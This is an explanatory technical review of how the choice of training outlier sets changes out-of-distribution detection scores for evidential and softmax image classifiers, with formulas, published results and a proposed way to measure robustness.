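# How the choice of training outliers affects out-of-distribution uncertainty scores

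## What is an evidential classifier, and why train it on outliers?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input comes from a different source than a model's training data. Image and text classifiers need it because they return one of their known labels for every input, including inputs that fit none of them. One family of methods adds foreign examples, called outliers, to the training data and penalises the classifier for confident outputs on them, in the hope that it will also be uncertain on foreign inputs it was not trained on. Several methods use this approach to train evidential classifiers, which are networks that output a distribution over class probabilities rather than a single set of probabilities.

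The choice of training outliers seems to matter a good deal. In the doctoral thesis *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Corbière (2022) found that the usual uncertainty scores of evidential classifiers are brittle to this choice. Direct evidence is limited, though, and comes mainly from one 2021 workshop paper by Corbière and four co-authors, which the thesis extends.

### Softmax classifiers and unfamiliar inputs

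Take a network that has learned to sort the photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes such as automobile and truck. For each image the network computes one real number per class, the logits z_1, …, z_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The ten probabilities sum to one, and there is no eleventh entry for "none of these". If the network is given a picture of a house number from SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from street photographs, it still has to divide the probability among automobiles, trucks and the other classes. Equal probabilities of 10% would at least be a usable warning. But *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) points out that deep classifiers tend to give high-confidence predictions on anomalous inputs, so a high probability is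 poor evidence that the input was familiar.

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the classifier's labelled training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source and typically belongs to none of the known classes. An OOD input can still belong to a known class, as in Corbière's example of a drawing of a dog shown to a classifier trained on photographs.

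A detector gives each input an uncertainty score and flags the input as OOD when the score passes a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the score separates OOD from in-distribution inputs across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution input, so a useless score has an AUROC of 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower values are better.

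Two sets of scores can have the same AUROC but very different FPR95. If 90% of the OOD inputs score above every in-distribution input and the other 10% score below all of them, AUROC is 90% and FPR95 is 10%. If every OOD input instead scores at the 90th percentile of the in-distribution scores, AUROC is still 90%, but FPR95 is 100% because every OOD input falls below the threshold, which is at the 95th percentile.

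Papers also differ in which class they treat as positive when computing FPR95. Hendrycks and colleagues treat anomalies as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. Values computed the other way round measure a different quantity and do not belong in the same column of a table.

### The Dirichlet output

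A softmax output is a single point in the set of all probability vectors, which mathematicians call the simplex. An evidential classifier outputs a distribution over the whole simplex. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, chose the Dirichlet distribution for this purpose, and for classification it has remained the usual choice. With K classes it has K positive parameters α_1, …, α_K and the density

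p(π | α) = [Γ(α0) / Π_k Γ(α_k)] · Π_k π_k^(α_k − 1), where α0 = Σ_k α_k

Here π is a vector of class probabilities and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole.

The network itself hardly changes. It computes logits z_k as before, and their exponentials, α_k = exp(z_k), are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The mean of this distribution is α_k/α0, where α0 is the sum of the parameters, and this is the same as the softmax output. Any softmax classifier can therefore be read as already outputting a Dirichlet distribution. The softmax discards α0, which is called the precision. The larger α0 is, the more tightly the distribution concentrates around its mean.

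A three-sided die shows why people read α0 as an amount of evidence. Someone who knows nothing about the die can start with the parameters (1, 1, 1), which make all probability vectors equally likely. Bayes' rule then adds the number of times each face has come up to that face's parameter. The parameters become (2, 2, 2) after three rolls, one of each face, and (20, 20, 20) after 57 rolls, nineteen of each. The mean is one third per face in both cases, but the die could still be heavily loaded after three rolls, which is hard to believe after 57.

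A classifier computes its α_k from the pixels, not from observed rolls, so only training can make them behave like counts.

### Six scores and their blind spots

A detector needs one number per input, and there are several ways to squeeze a Dirichlet distribution into one. First-order scores use only the expected class probabilities. The simplest is the maximum class probability, for which a low value signals uncertainty:

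max_k α_k/α0

Predictive entropy takes in the other classes too, and is highest when all of them are equally probable:

H = −Σ_k (α_k/α0) ln(α_k/α0)

Both depend only on the ratios α_k/α0, so neither can distinguish (2, 2, 2) from (20, 20, 20). Malinin and Gales showed this problem on artificial data with three classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points. Entropy was low on the data and high away from it when the clouds were well separated, as desired. But when the clouds overlapped, entropy was high both in the overlap and far from all the data, so high entropy could no longer be used to distinguish ambiguous inputs from those unlike the data.

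Second-order scores measure the spread of the Dirichlet distribution. Mutual information is the entropy of the mean minus the average entropy of the probability vectors that the distribution generates. In closed form, with ψ the digamma function (the derivative of ln Γ), it is

I = −Σ_k (α_k/α0) [ln(α_k/α0) − ψ(α_k + 1) + ψ(α0 + 1)]

Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because the average entropy cannot be negative. An output that assigns a very high probability to one class will therefore have low mutual information, no matter how little evidence supports it.

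Differential entropy is the entropy of the Dirichlet density itself:

h = Σ_k ln Γ(α_k) − ln Γ(α0) − Σ_k (α_k − 1)(ψ(α_k) − ψ(α0))

The differential entropy of a Dirichlet distribution is highest when the distribution is flat. It depends on both the amount of evidence and the position of the mean, and it drops sharply when some α_k fall well below one, because the density then concentrates along the edges of the simplex.

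Expected pairwise KL divergence asks for two probability vectors, drawn independently from the same Dirichlet distribution, and averages the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them. The KL divergence from q to p is the average of ln q − ln p under q, and it is zero only when q and p coincide. The formula looks as if it should be messy. But the expectations that Malinin and Gales list in their appendix reduce it to

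Σ_k (α_k/α0) [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α_k) − ψ(α0 + 1) + ψ(α0)]

and because ψ(x + 1) − ψ(x) = 1/x, each bracket equals 1/α_k − 1/α0. The sum is (K − 1)/α0.

Vacuity comes from subjective logic, a calculus of belief that can represent "don't know". Each class receives a belief mass of (α_k − 1)/α0, and vacuity is the mass left over, K/α0. With exponential outputs, an α_k can drop below one, and vacuity can then exceed one. In that case it is no longer a share of the total belief mass, but it still ranks inputs. For a fixed number of classes, precision, vacuity and expected pairwise KL divergence give all inputs the same uncertainty ranking, so they have the same AUROC. None of them depends on the position of the mean, so a confident prediction and a tie between all the classes get the same score if α0 is the same.

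Four outputs of a three-class network make the blind spots visible. Entropies are in natural logarithms.

| Parameters α | Maximum probability | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy | Expected pairwise KL | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.149 | −0.94 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| (20, 20, 20) | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.016 | −2.93 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| (58, 1, 1) | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.014 | −6.19 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
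| (5.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.063 | −17.49 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The output in the bottom row has a precision of only 6, the same as (2, 2, 2), but its mutual information is less than half as large, and its differential entropy is the lowest of the four, which would make it the most certain output. Second-order scores can therefore miss weak evidence. KLoS, which Corbière proposed, instead measures how far the predicted Dirichlet distribution is from the training target for the predicted class.

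The choice of score can make almost no difference on clean benchmark images. Malinin and Gales trained a CIFAR-10 network with outliers and computed maximum probability, entropy, mutual information and differential entropy. All four had an AUROC between 98.1% and 98.5% against SVHN, and between 94.3% and 94.6% against TinyImageNet, which contains 200 classes of everyday objects. The CIFAR-10 classes are distinct, so there is little ambiguity to make the scores differ. They then added heavy Gaussian noise to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, during both training and testing, and used Omniglot characters as OOD inputs. Differential entropy kept an AUROC of 99.8%. The AUROC of mutual information fell to 22.3%, which means that mutual information was usually higher for the noisy digits than for the Omniglot characters.

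Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, tabulate sixteen evidential methods and find no consensus on how to quantify epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge rather than from noise in the data. They also argue that the values have only a relative meaning, so a vacuity of 0.5 should not be read as "half ignorant". Relative values are enough for detection, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

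### Why labelled data cannot fix the precision

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy −ln p_y, where y is the correct label, and this leaves α0 undetermined. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies each α_k, and therefore α0, by about 148, but changes neither the softmax output nor the loss. So an ordinary classifier's α0 depends on incidental details of training, and Malinin and Gales concluded that an evidential classifier needs a different loss.

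A loss could set a target for the precision α0, say 110, on every labelled example. These examples are all in-distribution, so a network with α0 = 110 for every possible input, including house numbers and television static, would meet the target perfectly. A network might happen to produce low precision on unfamiliar inputs, through its architecture or some other regularity of training, but the loss does not require it. Outliers were added to training to supply examples on which high precision is penalised.

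Not every evidential method trains on outliers. The table in Jürgens and colleagues lists a KL term on OOD data for three of its sixteen methods. Many of the others regularise the output distribution in other ways, such as through its entropy.

### The outlier exposure loss

Outlier exposure, in its simplest form, works on an ordinary softmax classifier. The loss that Hendrycks and colleagues use for classification has two parts:

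L = E_in[−ln p_y(x)] + λ · E_aux[−(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k(x)]

E_in averages the usual cross-entropy over labelled in-distribution examples. E_aux averages the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output over the auxiliary outlier set, the OOD data that the developer uses in training. This second cross-entropy is smallest when the output gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, it is ln 10, or 2.30, for a uniform output and 6.12 for an output with 99% on one class and the rest spread evenly over the other nine. The weight λ sets how much the outliers count relative to the labelled data; Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

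A few epochs of fine-tuning on outliers raised the AUROC of maximum class probability for the CIFAR-10 classifier from 89.3% to 97.8%, averaged over several test sets. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection of images from the web. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, AUROC rose from 73.1% to 87.9%. For a classifier of newsgroup posts trained with Wikipedia sentences as outliers, it rose from 82.7% to 97.7%. The classifiers also became uncertain about inputs quite unlike the outliers. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers could detect emojis and street-sign letters as out-of-distribution.

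For an evidential classifier, however, this loss affects only the mean of the Dirichlet distribution, because it acts on the softmax output. Outliers with outputs (2, 2, 2) and (20, 20, 20) both have the lowest possible loss, but a detector that relies on precision would treat them very differently.

### The reverse-KL outlier loss

Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, put the loss on the Dirichlet distribution itself:

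L = E_in[KL(Dir(α(x)) ‖ Dir(τ^(y)))] + λ · E_aux[KL(Dir(α(x)) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))]

For a labelled example of class y, the target τ^(y) has the parameter b + 1 for class y and 1 for every other class, where the developer sets b by hand. For an outlier, the target is the flat distribution, with every parameter equal to 1. (In the paper, b and λ appear as β and γ.) The CIFAR-10 experiments used b = 100 and λ = 1, so a labelled image has the target (101, 1, …, 1), whose precision is b + K = 110 and whose mean puts about 92% on the correct class. An outlier's target has a precision of 10 and a mean of 10% per class. The loss therefore trains the classifier to give labelled images an α0 eleven times that of outliers, as well as different class probabilities.

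Writing the two KL terms out shows how closely related they are. With h(α) for the differential entropy defined above, and leaving out constants,

labelled example: −h(α) − b · [ψ(α_y) − ψ(α0)]

outlier: −h(α)

The −h(α) term favours a spread-out distribution and applies to both labelled examples and outliers. Labelled examples also have a second term, which is close to b times the ordinary cross-entropy because ψ(x) is close to ln x when x is large. The approximation leaves a small remainder that shrinks as α_y grows, so minimising the loss pushes the precision upwards on labelled data. The entropy term limits this increase, and the two balance at α0 = b + K. On outliers only the entropy term applies, so the output settles at the flat distribution. Differential entropy, used as a score, equals the outlier term of the loss with its sign changed, up to a constant, so it measures how well the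 network's output on an input meets the outlier target.

"Reverse" refers to the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. Malinin and Gales's 2018 paper put the target first, which caused problems when labels were ambiguous. If half of the annotators label a blurry image as a cat and half as a dog, the two labels combine into a target mixture with one peak at the cat corner of the simplex and another at the dog corner. A single Dirichlet distribution can cover both peaks only by spreading out, which lowers the precision α0 and makes the image resemble an out-of-distribution input. With the order reversed, the parameters of the two targets average to (51, 51, 1, …, 1), so the mean gives cat and dog equal probability and the precision stays at 110.

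The problem appeared in practice when Malinin and Gales trained CIFAR-10 networks with each version, without any auxiliary loss. The older version misclassified 14.7% of test images and the reversed one 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network. The reversed version also raised the AUROC of mutual information against LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, from 91.6% to 95.7%, though its gain against SVHN was within the variation between training runs.

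### Outliers for training and outliers for testing

Evaluators also use OOD data to test whether a detector works. The foreign inputs they show it make up the test OOD set, which should never be used in training. A developer rarely knows what foreign inputs a classifier will receive in deployment, so the test set has to represent the ones the developer did not anticipate. If it overlaps with the auxiliary outlier set, a high AUROC shows that the network can recognise outliers it was trained on, which is much easier than recognising unfamiliar ones.

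Hendrycks and colleagues removed from 80 Million Tiny Images every picture that also appears in the CIFAR collections. They also removed the ImageNet-1K images from the larger ImageNet set that served as outliers for their other classifiers. They chose λ on a separate set of validation outliers, not on the test sets. Some earlier methods had tuned their settings separately for each test set, which leaks information about the test data even when the training and test sets share no images.

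Removing duplicates may not be enough. Images from one collection share their resolution, their cropping and the habits of whoever assembled them, and a network can learn to recognise any of these. In the 2018 experiments of Malinin and Gales, a house-number classifier with CIFAR-10 as its auxiliary set reached an AUROC of 99.9% on held-out CIFAR-10 images. Malinin and Gales call this result unsurprising and also report results on other collections. The problem is clearer in a failed experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, who used images distorted with noise as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD inputs no better than before. A test set containing the same kind of noise would have hidden this failure.

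When the training and test outliers are kept separate, a single network's results can still vary widely between test sets. Malinin and Gales trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with TinyImageNet as the auxiliary set. Mutual information had an AUROC of 100.0% against LSUN, 84.8% against SVHN and 57.8% against CIFAR-10, which is not far above chance. An ensemble of five ordinary networks, trained without outliers, reached 76.5% on CIFAR-10. Malinin and Gales attribute the weak result to the classifier's limited accuracy and to the outlier set, and suggest that a better-chosen set would probably help. That is plausible, but they used only one outlier set for this classifier, so the experiment can't show how much of the shortfall was due to the outliers.

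## How much does detection change when only the outlier set is changed?

Isolating the effect of the outlier set requires training the same network several times with the same labelled data and loss, changing only the auxiliary outlier set, and evaluating every version with the same score and test OOD set. Few published experiments do this. For evidential classifiers, the evidence comes essentially from one experiment in *Beyond First-Order Uncertainty Estimation with Evidential Models for Open-World Recognition* (Corbière, Lafon and colleagues, 2021). The effect was large. One outlier set raised the AUROC of mutual information from 80.6% to 92.6%, and another lowered it to 78.5%.

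### Three outlier sets for a CIFAR-10 classifier

Corbière and colleagues trained VGG-16, a sixteen-layer convolutional image network, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. They trained three versions with the reverse-KL outlier loss, each using a different auxiliary set: the object photographs of CIFAR-100, the scene photographs of LSUN or the house numbers of SVHN. They trained a fourth version without outliers. The OOD test set was always TinyImageNet, with its images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels to match CIFAR-10.

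| Auxiliary outlier set | AUROC of mutual information | Change from no outliers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.6% | +12.0 |
| LSUN | 82.9% | +2.3 |
| SVHN | 78.5% | −2.1 |

Subtracting an AUROC from 100% gives the share of random pairs in which the CIFAR-10 image gets a higher uncertainty score than the TinyImageNet image. That share is 7.4% when the training outliers come from CIFAR-100 and 21.5%, almost three times as large, when they come from SVHN. Corbière and colleagues also ran nine detection methods on this test without training outliers and got AUROCs from 79.6% to 86.6%. Changing the outlier set moved the AUROC of a single score by 14 points, twice the gap between the best and worst of those nine methods.

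Corbière and colleagues don't state which task the four percentages belong to. Their experiment covered three: detecting OOD images, detecting the classifier's own mistakes, and detecting both together. The percentages must be for OOD detection alone, since mutual information scores 80.6% on that task in their main results and 83.4% on the combined one.

The gap of almost ten points between CIFAR-100 and the next best set is unlikely to come from random variation between training runs. The evidence that SVHN made detection worse is weaker. Without outliers, the AUROC of mutual information had a standard deviation of 0.8 points over five runs, and the paper doesn't report one for the networks trained with outliers. If those networks vary about as much, the drop of 2.1 points is about four standard errors if the SVHN figure is also an average of five runs, but only 2.4 if it comes from a single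 run.

There is also some doubt about the loss of the version without outliers. For a labelled example of class y, that loss is

−[ψ(α_y) − ψ(α0)] + w · KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

where w is a weight that the developer sets. Dividing by w turns this, up to a constant, into the labelled-data term of the reverse-KL loss with b = 1/w. So w = 0.01 gives a target precision of 110, the same as b = 100 did for Malinin and Gales. The 2021 paper gives w = 0.01 for every score. Corbière's thesis instead gives w = 0.001 for the second-order scores, because this improved them, and the target precision would then be 1,010. Both report the same 80.6%. If the thesis is right, the version without outliers may have had a more favourable precision target than the other three, and some of the 2.1 points could come from that and not from the house numbers. The differences between the three outlier sets don't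 depend on this baseline.

### Precision on unseen images

Corbière and colleagues also plotted the distribution of α0 on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet images for each version of the classifier. Without training outliers, the two distributions largely overlap, so a score based on precision can do little to separate the two datasets. According to the thesis, CIFAR-100 was the only one of the three outlier sets that seemed to lower α0 on the unseen TinyImageNet images.

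This fits the loss, which sets precision targets for the labelled images and the training outliers but not for TinyImageNet photographs. A network trained with SVHN as the outlier set can meet both targets by learning to recognise house numbers and keeping its precision high on everything else. Most TinyImageNet photographs would then get about as much precision as CIFAR-10 images. The plots are consistent with this explanation, but they can't show which image features the network used.

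Corbière and colleagues show the results after the swap only in a chart for maximum class probability and KLoS, the score that compares the output with the training target for the predicted class. They report that CIFAR-100 improved both scores as well as mutual information, and that KLoS was at least as good as the other two with every outlier set. Without outliers, maximum class probability reached 80.3% and KLoS 85.4%. They also report that KLoS without training outliers outperformed both other scores trained with LSUN or SVHN. If this holds for OOD detection alone, maximum class probability stayed below 85.4% with these two sets, a gain of at most about five points. The weak results of LSUN and SVHN would then not be limited to second-order scores.

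### Near the training data, or near the test data?

CIFAR-100 differs from LSUN and SVHN in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which difference made it the better outlier set. It has a hundred classes, while the others have ten. Like CIFAR-10, it shows objects rather than scenes or digits. It was also collected the same way as CIFAR-10, which the thesis suggests might explain why training on it generalized to other OOD images.

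The abstract of the 2021 paper points to a different relation, between the training outliers and the test OOD images. CIFAR-100 is close to both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, because all three consist mostly of photographs of everyday things. CIFAR-100 should beat the other two sets against almost any test set if closeness to the in-distribution data matters, but SVHN might well win against another collection of digits if closeness to the test data matters. A second test OOD set could have separated these explanations, but the experiment used only TinyImageNet.

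The outlier comparison also uses only one in-distribution set and one architecture. Corbière and colleagues ran other experiments with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and with a second architecture, ResNet-18, but did not vary the outliers in those. The workshop paper and the thesis report the same numbers, so they count as one piece of evidence.

### The same swap in softmax classifiers

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) ran a second experiment of this kind with ordinary softmax classifiers in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-100 with the outlier exposure loss of Hendrycks and colleagues. They used SVHN, CIFAR-10 or a set of generated images as outliers, and TinyImageNet was again an independent test set.

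The generated images are meant to be "near-OOD", which means that they look like the training photographs but belong to none of the known classes. Mukhoti and colleagues made them with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They added two terms to the generator's loss. The first favours images that resemble CIFAR-100 photographs, as measured by the internal features of a pretrained network. The second favours images on which six classifiers of different designs disagree, because disagreement suggests that an image fits none of the known classes. They then discarded the images on which the classifiers disagreed too little or too much. On ImageNet, the method produced images that contained patches of real objects in a strange order, but no recognisable object.

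| Auxiliary outlier set | ResNet-50, AUROC | WideResNet-28-10, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.52% | 81.84% |
| SVHN | 80.02% | 82.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.11% | 82.98% |
| Generated near-OOD images | 84.40% | 85.63% |

Mukhoti and colleagues see a clear ordering, with the generated images first, CIFAR-10 second and SVHN last. The generated images come first for both networks. The evidence for ranking CIFAR-10 above SVHN comes mostly from ResNet-50, because the two are only 0.2 points apart for WideResNet-28-10 and the paper doesn't report the spread over training runs for this experiment.

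The table gives ResNet-50 without outliers an AUROC of 79.52%, identical to the test accuracy printed for the same network, so one of the two may be a copying error. The accuracy seems more likely to be wrong, since Mukhoti and colleagues elsewhere report an accuracy of 78.26%, with a spread of 0.33, for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. They also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which likewise needs no threshold and rises in the same order for this network, from 76.6% without outliers to 77.8%, 78.7% and 80.7%. The ranking is therefore probably right, though the exact gain over no outliers may be wrong.

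The networks were also tested on the outlier sets they had not trained on. ResNet-50 detected SVHN with an AUROC of 81.0% when trained without outliers, 83.0% with CIFAR-10 outliers and 87.0% with the generated images. The corresponding figures for WideResNet-28-10 were 81.5%, 84.5% and 87.2%. The generated images were made to resemble CIFAR-100 photographs, which look nothing like the house numbers in SVHN, so outliers near the in-distribution data can help detect test images that are very different from those outliers.

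*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) provides contrary evidence from a much smaller experiment. A ResNet-18 learned to classify images as keyboards, porcupines or OOD, with cups and skyscrapers as the OOD training examples. It assigned bottles and cans to the OOD class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the outlier set. The failure may be due as much to the narrowness of the outlier set as to its distance from the test images, since two kinds of object cover little of the range of possible OOD images. An explicit OOD class is also a different training target from a uniform output.

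Changing the outlier set had a smaller effect on the networks of Mukhoti and colleagues than on the evidential classifier. The best and worst sets were 4.4 points apart for ResNet-50 and 2.9 for WideResNet-28-10, compared with 14.1 for the evidential classifier's mutual information score on CIFAR-10. AUROC was higher with outliers than without in all eighteen comparisons across the four test sets and both networks, by 0.5 to 6.2 points.

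The two experiments also differ in the in-distribution data, the networks, the scores and two of the three outlier sets, so they don't establish that evidential classifiers are more sensitive to the outlier set than softmax classifiers. The score alone can determine whether outliers improve or worsen detection. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) reports results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, averaged over six test OOD sets. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC of maximum class probability from 93.4% to 98.6%, and that of the energy score, which up to its sign is the logarithm of α0, from 94.5% to 98.6%. But when the energy score was combined with ReAct, which cuts off large activations inside the network, outlier exposure lowered its AUROC from 93.5% to 84.5%.

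### Wider differences between outlier sets

Large effects also occur outside the evidential family when the outlier sets differ enough. *RODEO* (2025) compares several sources of outliers on nine target datasets, from CIFAR-10 to medical scans. Detection performance on CIFAR-10 was 64.4% with Gaussian noise as the outliers and 87.3% with ImageNet photographs. ImageNet did better than noise on all nine datasets, by between 2.8 points for CT scans of the head and 30.3 points for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The poor results with noise are consistent with an earlier finding by Hendrycks and colleagues, who saw a classifier memorise noise without learning anything useful about other inputs.

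The medical results are more informative because they show that an outlier set that works well for one classifier can be mediocre for another. *RODEO* proposes generating outliers adapted to the target dataset. These did about as well as ImageNet outliers on CIFAR-10 (87.4% against 87.3%) and CIFAR-100 (79.6% for both). They did much better on the head scans (87.3% against 61.8%) and on a tumour detection dataset (89.0% against 71.8%), but slightly worse on MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of industrial products. A developer who tested only on the CIFAR datasets would have had no reason to prefer either source.

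Resemblance to the in-distribution data is not a reliable guide either. *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2023) compares outlier sets for a CIFAR-10 classifier whose training also pulls images of the same class together in feature space. TinyImageNet, whose objects are much like those in CIFAR-10, improved detection on every test set, but a collection of textures improved it more. The paper's explanation is that textures are generic and don't represent specific objects. This result is the opposite of what Corbière and colleagues' CIFAR-100 result would suggest, although both studies used CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, with different methods.

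Other swaps seem to matter little. *POEM* (2022) presents a method that selects outliers during training. The method remained competitive on CIFAR-10 when the auxiliary set was changed to 80 Million Tiny Images, with an average FPR95 of 1.56%. That swap was between two broad collections, so it is a milder test than a swap from objects to house numbers. The paper also warns that outlier exposure may be a poor choice when the available outliers are few or very different from the in-distribution data.

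### Recent work on time series and larger image sets

Some experiments from 2026 also vary the outliers, but change something else at the same time. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) covers 158 datasets of labelled time series, such as heart recordings and motion data. Its detector, HyperTF, measures how far a series lies from the training data in the network's feature space. Here near-OOD means series of the same kind as the in-distribution data (such as heart recordings from another dataset), and far-OOD means series of other kinds. Networks tested on near-OOD series train on far-OOD outliers, and vice versa, so that training never includes the kind of shift used in testing.

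On the datasets with several measurement channels, far-OOD outliers improved near-OOD detection, reducing FPR95 from 6.05% to 4.94%. Near-OOD outliers worsened far-OOD detection, raising FPR95 from 3.30% to 4.21%. The near-OOD outlier sets were smaller and less diverse, and mixing them with other data to increase their variety reduced FPR95 to 3.03%, below the level without outliers.

The harm was very uneven across types of data. FPR95 fell slightly or stayed about the same for all five of the largest types. The increase came entirely from the remaining types, grouped as "other" in the results, where FPR95 rose from 1.32% to 5.55%. So outliers can make a detector worse on some unfamiliar inputs while improving it on most. The comparison with no outliers holds the test data fixed, but the comparison between near and far outliers changes the test data along with the outlier set, so it doesn't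 isolate the effect of the choice of outliers.

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses larger images, from ImageNet. One experiment uses 100 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and replaces a more diverse outlier set, drawn from the larger ImageNet-21K, with 800 other ImageNet classes. Ordinary outlier exposure had an AUROC of 85.8% and an FPR95 of 69.2%. The paper's own method, RecOE, had a worse AUROC of 80.8% but a better FPR95 of 63.6%. Comparing these results with the paper's main results would not isolate the effect of changing the outliers, because the in-distribution data also shrank from 1,000 classes to 100.

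### No repetition with evidential classifiers

No one appears to have repeated Corbière and colleagues' swap with evidential classifiers, whether on images, on text or with larger models. Some evidential text classifiers do train on outliers. One in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) uses IMDB film reviews as in-distribution data and Amazon book reviews as outliers, but a single pairing can't show what effect other outliers would have had.

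The closest recent work with a large language model varies the number of classes rather than the outlier set. In *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, McNamara (2026) examined evidential versions of Llama3-8B on multiple-choice questions. Vacuity is K/α0, so a question with more answer options gets a higher vacuity at the same precision. When the in-distribution and OOD questions differed by a single option, AUROC changed by as much as 34.6 points for the standard evidential method, without any change in the model's predictions. That is more than twice the range Corbière and colleagues found between outlier sets. Their comparison avoids this problem because the CIFAR-10 classifier has ten classes for every input. A repetition with a language model would have to keep the number of options fixed, or a difference in the questions could be mistaken for an effect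 of the outliers.

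## How should robustness across outlier sets be measured?

An uncertainty score is robust to the choice of outliers if it detects the same unfamiliar inputs about equally well whichever outlier set the classifier trained on. Corbière and colleagues compared three training outlier sets on one test OOD set, so their results cover only one kind of unfamiliar image. A fuller measurement needs several test sets, repeated training runs and a summary that shows which outlier sets do harm.

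### Outlier sets by test sets by seeds

The results of such an experiment fit in a table with one column per test OOD set and one row per auxiliary outlier set, plus a first row for a baseline trained without outliers. Each cell is an average over several training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. A cell is left empty if its auxiliary set and test set come from the same collection.

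Mukhoti and colleagues come close to this design, though without repeated runs. Their AUROCs for WideResNet-28-10, a softmax classifier trained on CIFAR-100, are:

| Auxiliary outlier set | Test: SVHN | Test: CIFAR-10 | Test: generated near-OOD | Test: TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 80.5% | 62.7% | 81.8% |
| SVHN | – | 83.0% | 64.4% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | – | 64.5% | 83.0% |
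| Generated near-OOD | 87.2% | 84.3% | – | 85.6% |

The empty cells make row averages misleading. As training outliers, the generated images average 85.7% and CIFAR-10 averages 77.3%. Most of this 8.4-point gap arises because the generated images are also the hardest test set, which is missing from their own row. On the two test sets that both rows share, the gap is 2.7 points. Training with SVHN improved on the baseline by 0.9 to 2.4 points on every test set, yet its row average is only 0.1 points higher than the baseline's. Rows should therefore be compared only on shared test sets, or after subtracting the baseline's score in each column.

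Repeated runs are necessary because random variation alone produces differences between rows. Suppose three outlier sets are equally good and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as Corbière and colleagues' baseline did. If the variation is normally distributed and each set is run once, the best and worst results will differ by 1.4 points on average. With ten sets the expected difference is 2.5 points, so a range over ten sets is not comparable with a range over three. Averaging five seeds per set reduces these differences to 0.6 and 1.1 points.

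Comparing three outlier sets and a baseline, with five seeds each, requires twenty training runs. Adding test sets or uncertainty scores takes little compute by comparison, because the same twenty networks can be reused.

### Why an average over test sets is not enough

Researchers often train a classifier on one auxiliary outlier set and average its results over several test sets. This average estimates how well a classifier trained on those particular outliers handles varied unfamiliar inputs, and adding more test sets improves the estimate. But it doesn't measure how the results would change if the classifier were trained on a different outlier set.

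Method A might reach 95% with either of two training outlier sets, while method B reaches 97% with the first set and 80% with the second. A benchmark that supplies only the first set would rank B higher, no matter how many test sets it uses.

Measuring robustness still requires several test sets, because the effect of an outlier set can depend on the test data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that outlier exposure improved detection on most test sets with unfamiliar classes but not on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits differ so much from natural photographs. In Mukhoti and colleagues' results for WideResNet-28-10, generated images outperformed CIFAR-10 as outliers by almost the same margin on SVHN (2.8 points) and TinyImageNet (2.7 points). For ResNet-50, the margin was 4.1 points on SVHN and 1.3 on TinyImageNet.

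### Summaries of one column

For a fixed test set, let a_1, …, a_n be the AUROCs with n different outlier sets, each averaged over seeds, and let b be the AUROC without outliers. The published mutual-information figures are 92.6% with CIFAR-100, 82.9% with LSUN, 78.5% with SVHN and 80.6% without outliers. They give these summaries:

| Summary | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (a_1 + … + a_n)/n | 84.7% |
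| Worst case | smallest a_i | 78.5% |
| Range | largest a_i − smallest a_i | 14.1 points |
| Gain over no outliers | a_i − b, for each set | +12.0, +2.3, −2.1 points |
| Harmful sets | number of sets with a_i < b | 1 of 3 |

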